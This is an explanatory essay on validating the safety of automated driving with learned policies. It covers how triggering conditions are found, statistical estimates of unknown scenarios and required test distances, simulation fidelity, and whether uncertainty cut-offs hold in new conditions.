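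*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. The standard doesn't specify how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how probable they may be. Burton and McDermid think some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in systems of this complexity.

### Reasoning about causes

A cause tree starts from a hazardous behaviour and works down to its possible causes. A car might fail to slow down for a work zone because it did not detect the cones, and it might not have detected them because they were dirty, knocked over or behind a lorry. Each cause at the bottom is a possible triggering condition. Abbaspour and colleagues use such a tree to identify the chains of causes for which they propose separate thresholds.

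System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, examines how the parts of a system control one another. Analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, sensors, actuators and people involved, and ask when each control action would be unsafe. For example, it is unsafe for a car to maintain its speed if a road worker has just turned a sign from "slow" to "stop". The analysts then look for what could cause each unsafe action, including cases where every component works as designed.

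Both methods depend on what the analysts can imagine, and neither measures how often a trigger leads to failure. Developers can test a suspected trigger by running the same simulated scenario with and without it, as *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes. They can also vary the trigger's strength to find the point at which it begins to affect the outcome. But the paper describes real-world triggering conditions as infinite in number and impossible to cover by hand.

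### A network of sensor limits

A Bayesian network can attach probabilities to the causes of failure that experts suggest. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes one for a neural network that detects vehicles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Two experts proposed the causes of missed vehicles, such as other objects hiding them or reflections from a wet road. The researchers then calculated the probabilities from recordings made mostly on highways around Stuttgart. If the detector missed 30 of 100 mostly hidden vehicles, for example, the probability of a miss in that situation would be 0.3.

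This network covers only triggers the experts already know. Adee, Gansch and colleagues therefore looked for scenes the network could not explain in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). They set aside a fifth of the data and searched it for scenes with more improbable results than chance would produce. On average, this narrowed the search to about 4% of the scenes, few enough for experts to inspect.

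In the trial that produced the most unexplained scenes for missed vehicles, the experts found no new cause in 29 scenes and a possible one in 33. They cited dense traffic and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, cars loaded on a trailer five times and construction twice. When the researchers added traffic density to the network as a cause of missed vehicles, the number of unexplained scenes fell by about 25%, so the experts accepted it as a trigger. They rejected whether a vehicle was parked or moving as a trigger because adding it increased that number.

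The experts' original list therefore omitted an important trigger, even for a single type of sensor used mostly on highways. The researchers could not test construction or loaded trailers because the data did not label them. They also could not tell whether urban driving mattered, since only 0.4% of the data came from urban roads. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the revised network may still be incomplete, and that traffic density might only be a proxy for another cause. Gansch and co-authors (2025) have since compared causal Bayesian networks with fault trees, which resemble cause trees, as ways to combine such data with expert knowledge.

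### Searching in simulation

Search algorithms can find failures without an expert suggesting the cause. They vary the speeds, gaps and positions in a simulated scenario, run the policy, keep the variants that come closest to a crash and vary those again. However, they can vary only the features that engineers have built into the simulator. If the simulator does not include steam rising from manholes, the search cannot reveal that steam makes the car brake.

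A language model can suggest scenarios from a written description of the system and its surroundings. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested this on a simulated robot with a learned policy. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model designed the layouts and a second criticised them. If the robot did badly in a layout, the program prompted for similar ones; otherwise, it prompted for something new.

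The researchers compared 512 of the language model's layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran the robot 50 times in every layout. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language model's layouts. But these covered less of the range of possible layouts, so the researchers recommend using both methods.

The language model's advantage may come partly from more crowded layouts. It usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generators varied both numbers. The robot had trained with only five movable obstacles, all of the smallest size. The researchers would have to compare the language model's layouts with random ones that also have ten obstacles and 20 tiles to find out whether its layouts are harder or just fuller. Some of its layouts exceeded the permitted ten obstacles, so failures in those layouts are not evidence about the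 robot's intended operating conditions.

### Nearly ten million combinations

Even a short list of attributes produces more combinations than developers can examine one by one. If they describe each scenario by ten attributes, such as weather, light, road type and traffic density, and allow five values for each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. An eleventh attribute would raise the number to almost 49 million.

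Developers could manage with far fewer tests if every failure depended on only one or two attributes, because there are 1,125 possible pairs of values and each test covers 45 of them. There are 15,000 possible triples. But the policy might fail to detect a worker in dark clothing only at dusk, on a wet road, with headlights approaching, and tests that cover every pair can miss this combination. Burton and McDermid expect that complex interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system will be the hardest triggers to predict.

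Developers can run many tests in simulation, but these may still not be enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that the required number of scenarios was about ten times what developers could feasibly simulate.

### What is harder with a learned policy

Analysts have no complete specification of a learned policy to reason from. If the policy turns camera images directly into a planned path, a branch of the cause tree may end at "the network misjudged the scene", which is not a testable condition. Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks and exclude systems in which it handles the whole chain from sensing to action, because these would raise many further unresolved questions.

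The trigger may also fit no human category. Hodge and colleagues look for triggers by grouping failures according to the language model's descriptions of its layouts. Two of the three layouts with the lowest rewards had "dense clusters of obstacles near the agent's starting point", which the researchers list as a triggering condition. But the description of the third layout mentions a reduced density of obstacles near the centre, where the robot starts. The descriptions are evidence of what the language model intended, not of why the robot failed. The actual trigger could be an angle between obstacles that nobody would think to describe. The researchers could test their proposed trigger by varying only the number of obstacles near the start.

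If developers cannot describe a trigger, they cannot estimate its exposure share or tell an operator to avoid it. They may be able to train a detector to recognise it, but they then need separate evidence that the detector works.

Retraining can also change the list of triggers, so developers would have to recheck the old ones and search for new ones. Their old tests may no longer be useful. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that changes lanes into a gap that is too small. A new version that keeps a larger distance might not change lanes at all in the same test, so the test would provide no evidence about how safely it changes lanes.

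### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers cannot list unknown triggers, but they can estimate how often they will meet them. Suppose a test fleet has recorded 2,000 triggering events, and engineers have sorted them by type. Forty types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new type:

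types seen once / all events = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

The reason is that if any one of the 2,000 events had happened last, it would have been of a new type only if no other event was of the same type. This is true of 40 events.

This figure is a share of triggering events, not a crash rate. If the fleet drove 2 million km, it had one triggering event per 1,000 km, so it should meet new types at a rate of about 20 per million km. If one in ten of these events caused a crash, unlisted triggers would add 2 crashes per million km, a fifth of the limit of 10. If one in two did, unlisted triggers alone would reach the limit. The developers can't tell from the Good–Turing estimate which fraction is closer to the truth.

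Hauer and colleagues propose a test for deciding when a list of scenario types is complete. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete a set. If a type makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, the probability of missing it in S independent samples is

(1 − p)^S

For a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, the probability of not having seen it falls to 1% after about 46,000 samples. Hauer and colleagues simulated how many samples it would take to see such a type as well as all 45 known types in an invented highway dataset, and got 46,561. The dataset contained 50,000 samples, so they considered the list complete for types at least that common. For a type ten times rarer, they calculated that 512,982 samples would be needed, so data collection would have to continue.

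They conclude that there is a 99% probability that no type that common is missing. The calculation shows only that if such a type existed, the data would have had a 99% chance of including it. The list also contains traffic situations, such as a lane change, but not the conditions that make a policy fail in them. A developer could know every type of lane change without knowing that the policy misjudges loaded trailers.

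Both methods work poorly if many different rare types of trigger together account for a substantial share of events (a heavy tail). The coupon-collector test may then never end. At a 99% confidence level, it fails if even one type on the list has appeared fewer than about five times, because the calculation assumes that the data would not reliably include a type that rare. Developers could pass the test by merging rare types into broader ones, but the list would then be less useful for finding causes.

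The Good–Turing estimate still works with a heavy tail, but the share of events that are of a new type may fall very slowly. If the number of types grows with the square root of the number of events, reducing that share from 2% to 0.2% takes 100 times as many events. The fleet would need 200,000 events, or 200 million km at the example's rate. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that a heavy tail could make it too expensive to find enough unknown hazards before release, even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

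Both calculations also assume independent samples from traffic that does not change. If test cars pass the same damaged barrier ten times, they record ten events of one type. That type no longer counts as seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate is too low. When electric scooters appear in a city, an estimate from earlier years does not account for the new ways a policy may fail. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains.

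### The argument for unknown scenarios

Developers can argue that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable without estimating how many there are:

1. The test drives are a representative sample of later operation.
2. The policy does not change between the tests and release.
3. Harmful events occur independently and at a constant average rate.
4. The fleet had so few harmful events, from any cause, that the total rate is below the limit at the chosen level of confidence.
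5. Unknown scenarios cause part of this total, so their contribution must also be below the limit.

The last step is simple arithmetic, and the fourth depends on how far the fleet has driven. The independence assumption fails if crashes cluster, for example in one week of snow, which a test lasting a few months could easily miss. Retraining breaks the second assumption, so the developers have to repeat at least some of the tests.

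The first premise is the weakest. Suppose the policy has 4.7 crashes per million km except when one unknown trigger is present. With the trigger, it has 6,000 crashes per million km, or about one every 170 km. If the trigger is present on 0.1% of the distance driven in service, the policy would average about 10.7 crashes per million km there, above the limit of 10. If the trigger were present on only 0.01% of the test distance, the average in tests would be 5.3. A longer test with the same mix of roads would only make the developers more confident in this underestimate.

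If developers know that a condition can trigger failure, they can correct for a difference between how often it occurs in testing and in service. For example, if work zones account for 0.5% of the test distance but 1% of the distance in service, developers can give the crashes there twice the weight. They cannot do this for a trigger they have not identified, so they have to rely on how they chose the test drives, ideally by drawing routes and times at random from the trips the service will make. In practice, they may not know those trips yet, and test fleets often drive where the company has a depot and staff.

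An overall limit therefore avoids the need for a list only if the tests are representative. Checking this requires developers to compare the tests with later operation condition by condition, which again requires a list. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the total risk is limited. The unknown scenarios could all endanger road crews, so the fairness objection remains.

Developers can strengthen the first premise by starting service on the test routes and expanding gradually, so that each month's driving is a reasonable sample of the next month's. *Positive Trust Balance* describes monitoring in service as essential, alongside improvement before release. Simulation helps less with this premise because engineers have to choose what to simulate. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

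Burton and McDermid also want engineers to build systems that can cope with triggers nobody foresaw. For example, a car could slow down whenever its sensors disagree, whatever the reason. This could reduce the harm from unlisted triggers, but not if every sensor were wrong in the same way.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Developers could test a list of failure triggers by publishing it before release and then recording every failure in service, including near misses. Independent reviewers would decide which failures the list covers, since its authors could interpret an entry like "poor visibility" to include almost anything. The most useful result would be the share of harm caused by unlisted triggers, because a simple count of failures would give a harmless one the same weight as one that kills a road worker.

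They would need to repeat this after each major retraining and in each new city. If unlisted triggers caused 2% of the harm each time, regulators could set limits for the listed conditions and reserve a small part of the total risk for unlisted ones. If the share stayed near 30%, limits on the listed conditions would leave out much of the risk, and regulators would have to rely more on an overall limit and gradual expansion.

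## How much evidence each condition needs

Developers have to estimate the crash rate in each condition to tell whether a policy meets a limit there. They usually describe their evidence either by coverage, the range of situations they tested, or by how far the system drove and how often it crashed.

### What coverage measures

Coverage can refer to attribute values, to combinations of values, or to the share of real driving that the tested combinations represent. Suppose developers describe each test by weather (clear or rain), light (day or night) and place (ordinary road or work zone), which gives six values and eight combinations. In service, clear days on ordinary roads make up 60% of the distance driven and work zones make up 1%.

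| Tests | Values covered | Combinations covered | Exposure covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear day on an ordinary road and a rainy night in a work zone | 100% | 25% | About 60% |
| All four combinations on ordinary roads | 83% | 50% | 99% |
| All eight combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second set of tests misses only 1% of the distance, but 11% of the invented policy's crashes happen in that 1%. The third set reaches 100% on every measure, but if the policy drives each of the four work-zone tests only once, it will almost certainly complete them all without a crash.

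Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage only records which situations the developers have tried. The percentage also depends on how the developers divide continuous quantities such as rainfall, since two categories of rain are easier to cover than ten. A test in each category represents the rest of that category only if the policy's behaviour changes smoothly between conditions, and Betschinske and colleagues report that this does not hold in general. They also found no published figure for how much coverage is enough.

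### Distance without a crash

Crash counts do lead to an estimate of risk. If the probability of a crash in any one km is p, and each km is independent of the others, the probability of driving n km without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this to be no more than δ, the largest tolerable chance that a system with crash rate p passes by luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and −ln δ is about 3, so the required distance is about 3/p. This is another form of the ISO 21448 formula for test distance.

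The best-known use of the bound is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. To estimate a death rate at that level to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. That is roughly 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

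One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, asked why the calculation assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in commercial service, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision about release.

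Kalra and Paddock are less pessimistic about common events. A few million miles without crashes or injuries could be enough to show that the rates of both are acceptable.

The required distance also depends on how much confidence the testers want. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, but according to Betschinske and colleagues, its worked example uses 67%. For a limit of 10 crashes per million km, lowering the confidence from 95% to 67% reduces the distance from 300,000 km to about 111,000 km, but it raises the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck from 5% to 33%.

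### The distances in the three-condition example

The last column shows how far a fleet would have to drive in the ordinary mix of conditions to cover the required distance in the relevant condition.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Crash-free distance in the condition | Ordinary driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 per million km overall | 300,000 km | 300,000 km |
| At most 9 in clear weather | 333,000 km | 370,000 km |
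| At most 18 in rain | 166,000 km | 1.8 million km |
| At most 28 in work zones | 107,000 km | 10.7 million km |
| At most 10 in work zones | 300,000 km | 30 million km |

A limit based on the human crash rate in work zones is higher than a limit of 10 there, so it takes about a third as much driving to verify. Both limits take far more ordinary driving to verify than the overall limit, because only 1% of the fleet's driving is in work zones.

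Any crash raises these figures. If testers allow up to k crashes, the distance n has to satisfy

Σ e^(−pn) (pn)ⁱ / i! ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k

where p is again the limit per km. The next table applies this to the limit of 28 in work zones. Its last column gives the chance of passing for a good policy with a true rate of 14, half the human rate.

| Crashes allowed | Distance in work zones | Ordinary driving needed | Chance that the good policy passes |
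|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107,000 km | 10.7 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 169,000 km | 16.9 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 225,000 km | 22.5 million km | 39% |
| 12 | 694,000 km | 69 million km | 82% |

A policy twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail the shortest test about four times in five. Testers need more than six times the distance to pass such a policy reliably.

Testers have to choose the number of allowed crashes in advance. If they extend a failed test until the results look better, an unsafe system gets more chances to pass by luck. A sequential test, which specifies in advance how to weigh the evidence after every crash, avoids this problem and doesn't require a restart. But Betschinske and colleagues show that it seldom shortens the minimum test distance. At 99% confidence, it does so only if testers accept a more than 90% chance of failing a system that is good enough.

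### Testing rare conditions more often

A test fleet that seeks out work zones needs to drive 107,000 km in them, compared with 10.7 million km of ordinary driving if it encounters them by chance. To calculate the overall crash rate from such a test, developers estimate the rate in each condition separately and weight it by that condition's exposure share.

Extra driving in work zones can make the overall estimate less precise if it replaces driving in clear weather. Suppose the fleet has 300,000 km to drive. In the ordinary mix of conditions, the standard error of the invented policy's average would be about 4.2 crashes per million km. Splitting the distance equally among clear weather, rain and work zones would raise it to about 5.8. The developers would know much more about work zones, but the estimate for clear weather, which still has 90% of the weight in the average, would be based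 on only 100,000 km.

Reweighting assumes that the exposure shares are correct and that the work zones in the test resemble those the service will meet. Test drivers may, for example, visit work zones mostly in daylight. Developers can correct for this with importance sampling, a form of reweighting, if they know how much of the service will take place at night. Studies of simulated scenarios often use importance sampling, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that applied it to road testing. They warn against choosing routes based only on a correlation with failures. A road may have produced many failures by chance, or because of a feature that a different system would handle well.

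### Scenarios or miles

In scenario-based testing, developers choose situations that they expect to be difficult and run them in simulation, on a test track or on the road. In mile-based testing, the system encounters situations as often as they occur in service. Zhao and colleagues compare how much risk remains after each type of testing if developers find a fault and fix it completely.

In their simplest model, a policy has one fault, which makes it fail in a fraction q of randomly chosen scenarios. After t random tests, the expected remaining risk is

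q(1 − q)ᵗ

because the fault survives only if every test misses it. In scenario-based testing, developers divide the situations into n types and run tᵢ tests of type i, each of which reveals the fault with probability dᵢ. The expected remaining risk is then q multiplied by (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ for every type.

Suppose scenario-based testing divides 1,000 tests equally among 100 scenario types, so each type gets ten. A fault occurs in only one type, where it causes one failure in 20 tests.

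| Share of real driving | Found by ten tests of each type | Found by 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 99% |

Scenario-based testing is better at finding the fault if the faulty type is rarer than one in a hundred, and mile-based testing is better if it is more common. If the fault is in work zones, which have a 1% share, the two methods do about equally well. Developers who suspect work zones can give them more than ten tests, but the advantage then comes from having suspected the right type.

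Finding more faults does not always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could remove hundreds of such faults and barely change the crash rate. They can estimate the crash rate from scenario tests only if they know how common each scenario is.

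### Simulation

Simulation can affordably supply the missing distance if crashes are as frequent in the simulator as they would be on the road. Developers already replay recorded drives through new software, so they do not need a new road test after each change. But a recording from one camera does not show what a different camera, or the same one mounted higher, would have captured. Betschinske and colleagues found a company's 2021 claim that it could convert old recordings for new sensors, but they found no published method for checking the result.

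Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of how well simulated and real results agree, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator has (ε, α) fidelity if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

where θ̂ₛ and θ̂ᵣ are the failure rates per scenario estimated from simulation and from the road. In their invented example, ε is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability of agreement within 2 points comes to 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the probability to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, record 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs (2.9%), and just pass.

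They can now run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a rate between 2.7% and 3.0% at 95% confidence. But that range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%, and a tolerance of 2 percentage points is large for a rate near 3%. Agreement between the simulator and the road results is also weaker evidence if the engineers adjusted the simulator until it matched those 500 scenarios.

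The measure is harder to apply to crashes. At 28 crashes per million km and 2 km per work zone, 500 passes would almost certainly include no crashes, so a simulator in which the car never crashed would appear to agree with them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call their example a first step. They add that similar failure rates can come from quite different failures. To trust a simulator for rare events, developers also need evidence that its physical models are sound.

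### Near misses and other precursors

Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so developers can count them sooner and use extreme value analysis to extrapolate to the crash rate. Suppose a car passes within 1 m of a road worker once per 1,000 km in work zones, and within 0.5 m once per 10,000 km. If contact is ten times rarer still, the car will hit a worker once per 100,000 km. A test of 20,000 km would provide about 20 passes within 1 m and two within 0.5 m, enough for a rough estimate.

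This method assumes that crashes are the extreme cases of whatever produces near misses, which may not be true for a learned policy. Near misses help predict crashes if the policy usually detects workers but passes slightly too close to them. But if it occasionally fails to detect a worker at all, it will drive straight at the person, and the distances it kept from other workers don't help predict that failure. Betschinske and colleagues consider the approach promising. In published work on ordinary driving, it predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving distance than counting crashes requires. However, the predictions varied with the measure of closeness, and there are no established rules for choosing one.

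Developers can also count an internal event that has to happen before the dangerous behaviour. An emergency brake, for instance, has to predict a collision wrongly before it brakes without cause:

rate of unwarranted braking = rate of false predictions × share that lead to braking

Suppose the brake is allowed to act without cause at most once per 10,000 km, and it makes a false prediction once per 100 km. Then at most one false prediction in 100 may lead to braking. Showing this at 97.5% confidence takes 369 false predictions without braking, or about 37,000 km. (This uses half of the allowed 5% error, and the other half is for estimating the rate of false predictions.) Testing the brake directly would take 30,000 km. The method saves distance only if the developers can use older recordings to estimate the share of false predictions that lead to braking, and they then have to show that those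 recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction.

### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

All these distances assume that nobody knows anything about the system before the test. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic, since any developer would take many precautions, and prefers to ask how much the crash-free driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

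Bayesian statistics can express that earlier confidence as a prior distribution over possible crash rates, which the test results update. But the choice of prior can shorten a test without any new knowledge. With a prior that treats all crash rates as equally likely, a limit of 10 crashes per million km again requires 300,000 km without a crash. Jeffreys' prior, which many statisticians regard as neutral but which gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces this to 192,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the first prior until there is an agreed way to turn expert knowledge into numbers.

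Developers could also borrow evidence from other conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a framework that keeps a separate estimate for each condition and combines them according to exposure. They tested it on a neural network that detects people and vehicles in images from a large driving dataset.

| Condition | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
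| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The combined figure of 65% does not show the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk, which is based on only 22 people. The framework gives this condition a higher uncertainty because the sample is small. If several of these people were in the same image, the evidence is even weaker because they are not fully independent, but the framework still counts each person as a separate trial. The exposure-weighted total is also 65%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of a simple count because it includes uncertainty about rare conditions and about how often each one occurs.

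CUBICS shares evidence between conditions only when it is unclear which one applied. If the context suggests an 80% chance of rain, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. CUBICS does not use results from clear weather to estimate performance in fog, so it shows developers where they need more data but does not reduce how much they need. Herd and colleagues leave hierarchical models, which could make such estimates, to future work.

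A hierarchical model estimates from the data how much conditions usually differ, then moves the estimate for a rare condition towards the others. Suppose the combined result counts as much as 20 extra people in fog, 13 of them detected. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk then rises from 25% to 43%. This is an improvement if the 22 people were an unlucky sample. If the detector really does fail in fog, the new estimate obscures a weakness that separate estimates would have revealed. The method assumes that conditions are similar enough for data from one to improve the estimate for another, which is least certain in the unusual conditions that have little data.

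The detection rate also differs from a crash rate because Herd and colleagues count a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car. They point out that with a realistic list of conditions, many conditions would have almost no data. Their own data contain only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it.

### What current data can support

Real human crash rates are lower than those in the three-condition example, so the required distances are longer. The table below uses the 2013 US rates from Kalra and Paddock and applies the same limit to a condition with a 1% exposure share.

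| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show the rate overall | Ordinary driving to show it in the 1% condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 million |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 27.5 billion |

A developer with a large test fleet can therefore verify an overall limit on crashes or injuries before release, as well as separate limits for conditions as common as rain. To verify a crash limit for work zones, the fleet would have to deliberately drive about 1.6 million miles in them, or fewer if the limit reflected a higher human crash rate there. A large commercial fleet can accumulate those miles in ordinary service. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles would include 2.7 million in work zones if work zones made up 1% of the total, although those miles would span several software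 versions.

Directly verifying an overall limit on deaths takes about as much driving as Waymo has done in total, so no developer can do it before release. Separate limits on deaths in rare conditions cannot be directly verified even after release. A regulator who wants them has to rely on near misses, simulation or a reasoned argument, and accept the assumptions of each. Run-time limits need more evidence than fixed ones unless developers can show that results from one setting apply to the next.

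When there is too little data about a condition, the decision to allow driving in it depends on who has the burden of proof. After 3 million km of ordinary driving, the hypothetical policy would have driven 30,000 km in work zones and crashed there about twice, compared with about once for human drivers over the same distance. Two crashes in 30,000 km are compatible with a rate well below the limit of 28 per million km and with one far above it. The policy must therefore stay out of work zones if the developers have to show that it meets the limit, but it can continue to drive there if the regulator has to show that it exceeds the limit.

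## Whether a threshold set in one condition holds in another

Developers with little data from rain may want to reuse a threshold they set in clear weather. Most research on whether this works concerns operating thresholds, such as the level of detector uncertainty above which the vehicle ignores an object.

### How a cut-off gets a guarantee

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a cut-off for a finished model so that its error rate stays below a limit with a stated probability. The developers fix the limit α and a list of candidate cut-offs in advance. For each candidate, they calculate how likely results at least as good as theirs would be if the true error rate exceeded α. The candidate passes if this probability, the p-value, is at most a chosen level δ.

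Suppose a detector may report a non-existent object in at most 10% of frames, δ is 5%, and the developers have 1,000 independent frames.

| Cut-off on uncertainty | Frames with a false object | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | Below 0.1% | Pass |
| 0.15 | 80 | About 2% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 95 | About 32% | Fail |

The developers test the cut-offs in order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. The cut-off of 0.20 fails because its observed error rate of 9.5% is too close to the 10% limit to rule out a true rate above it, so they use 0.15, the last one that passed. Stopping at the first failure lets them try many cut-offs without requiring stronger evidence for each. They can choose an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

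The method assumes nothing about how the detector works, but its guarantee requires the frames used to set the cut-off to be independent draws from the same distribution as the frames in service, with the same mix of weather, distances and places. Suppose the error rate at the chosen cut-off is 5% in clear weather and 40% in rain. If it rains in 10% of frames, the average is 8.5%, which is within the limit. If the system is used in a city where it rains in half the frames, the same cut-off gives an average error rate of 22.5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to image classification, likewise guarantees only a population rate and does not cover individual images or arbitrary shifts in the data. Adaptive conformal inference does not need this assumption, but it guarantees only an average over a long stream of predictions.

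### Moving a cut-off to a new condition

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when developers use a threshold set for one condition in another. They point out that a statistical example in ISO 21448 assumes one environment and does not cover others.

Two researchers from Kempten University of Applied Sciences trained a separate car detector on lidar recordings from each of two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Each detector consists of four neural networks and reports a car only if at least three of them detect it. The researchers measured uncertainty with two indicators. The spatial indicator rises as the networks' estimates of the car's position and size diverge, and the existence indicator rises as their confidence that a car is there falls. The detector discards a detection if the indicator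 exceeds the cut-off.

The limit applies to the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts in a frame, averaged over all frames. A detection is wrong if, for example, there is no car or the predicted box overlaps the real one too little. Patel and Jung set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, as well as exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

Each cut-off was chosen with Learn then Test in one condition and applied unchanged to separate data from another condition. The 95% confidence interval for the error share then determined which of three outcomes applied.

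| Outcome | Confidence interval | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Use the cut-off if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Set a separate cut-off, restrict where the vehicle drives or add another safeguard |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

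Patel and Jung transferred cut-offs between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. The transfer between datasets also changed the detector, so it tests whether a cut-off carries over from one detector to another, not whether one detector works in a new place.

They repeated the tests on five random splits of the same frames. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a verdict of applicable or not applicable. In the next table, "failed" means not applicable, and each entry is for the indicator that failed more often.

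| Cut-off moved from | 1% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | Failed on 1 of 5 splits (KITTI) | Failed on at least 4 of 5 |
| Far to near | Failed on 3 of 5 splits (nuScenes) | Passed on all 5 |
| Clear to rain | No failures | Failed on at least 4 of 5 |
| Rain to clear | No failures | Passed on all 5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Failed on all 5 | Failed on all 5 |

At the 10% limit, cut-offs set at near distance and in clear weather failed in the harder conditions, while those set in the harder conditions passed in the easier ones. At the 0.1% and 0.01% limits, there was too little data to choose any cut-off.

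The cut-offs that passed at the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Cut-offs chosen in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so moving cut-offs between conditions was not the main reason for the loss. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a detector that reports almost nothing can meet any of these limits. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the labelled cars before it applied a cut-off, though the labels include distant and hidden cars. Keeping 29% of those detections would leave the planner with about 12% of the labelled cars.

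Patel and Jung therefore want a second limit, on missed objects. Their nuScenes networks had completed only about half the planned training, so a better detector might keep more cars at the same limit.

### Why the usual measure missed the change in rain

Engineers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how AUROC changed in four of the moves that led to failures.

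| Move | AUROC | Wrong detections before any cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC was slightly higher in rain than in clear weather. But with the cut-off chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain.

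AUROC does not capture this because it measures how well an indicator separates wrong detections from correct ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Suppose a cut-off accepts 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in any weather. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts about 54 correct and 7 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 are wrong, this share rises to 15%, although the indicator separates them equally well.

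The average error rate per frame also depends on how the errors are spread over frames. One wrong detection gives a frame an error rate of 10% if ten detections were accepted, and 100% if it was the only one. In rain, the share of all accepted detections that were wrong rose from 12% to 17%, and the per-frame average rose by more.

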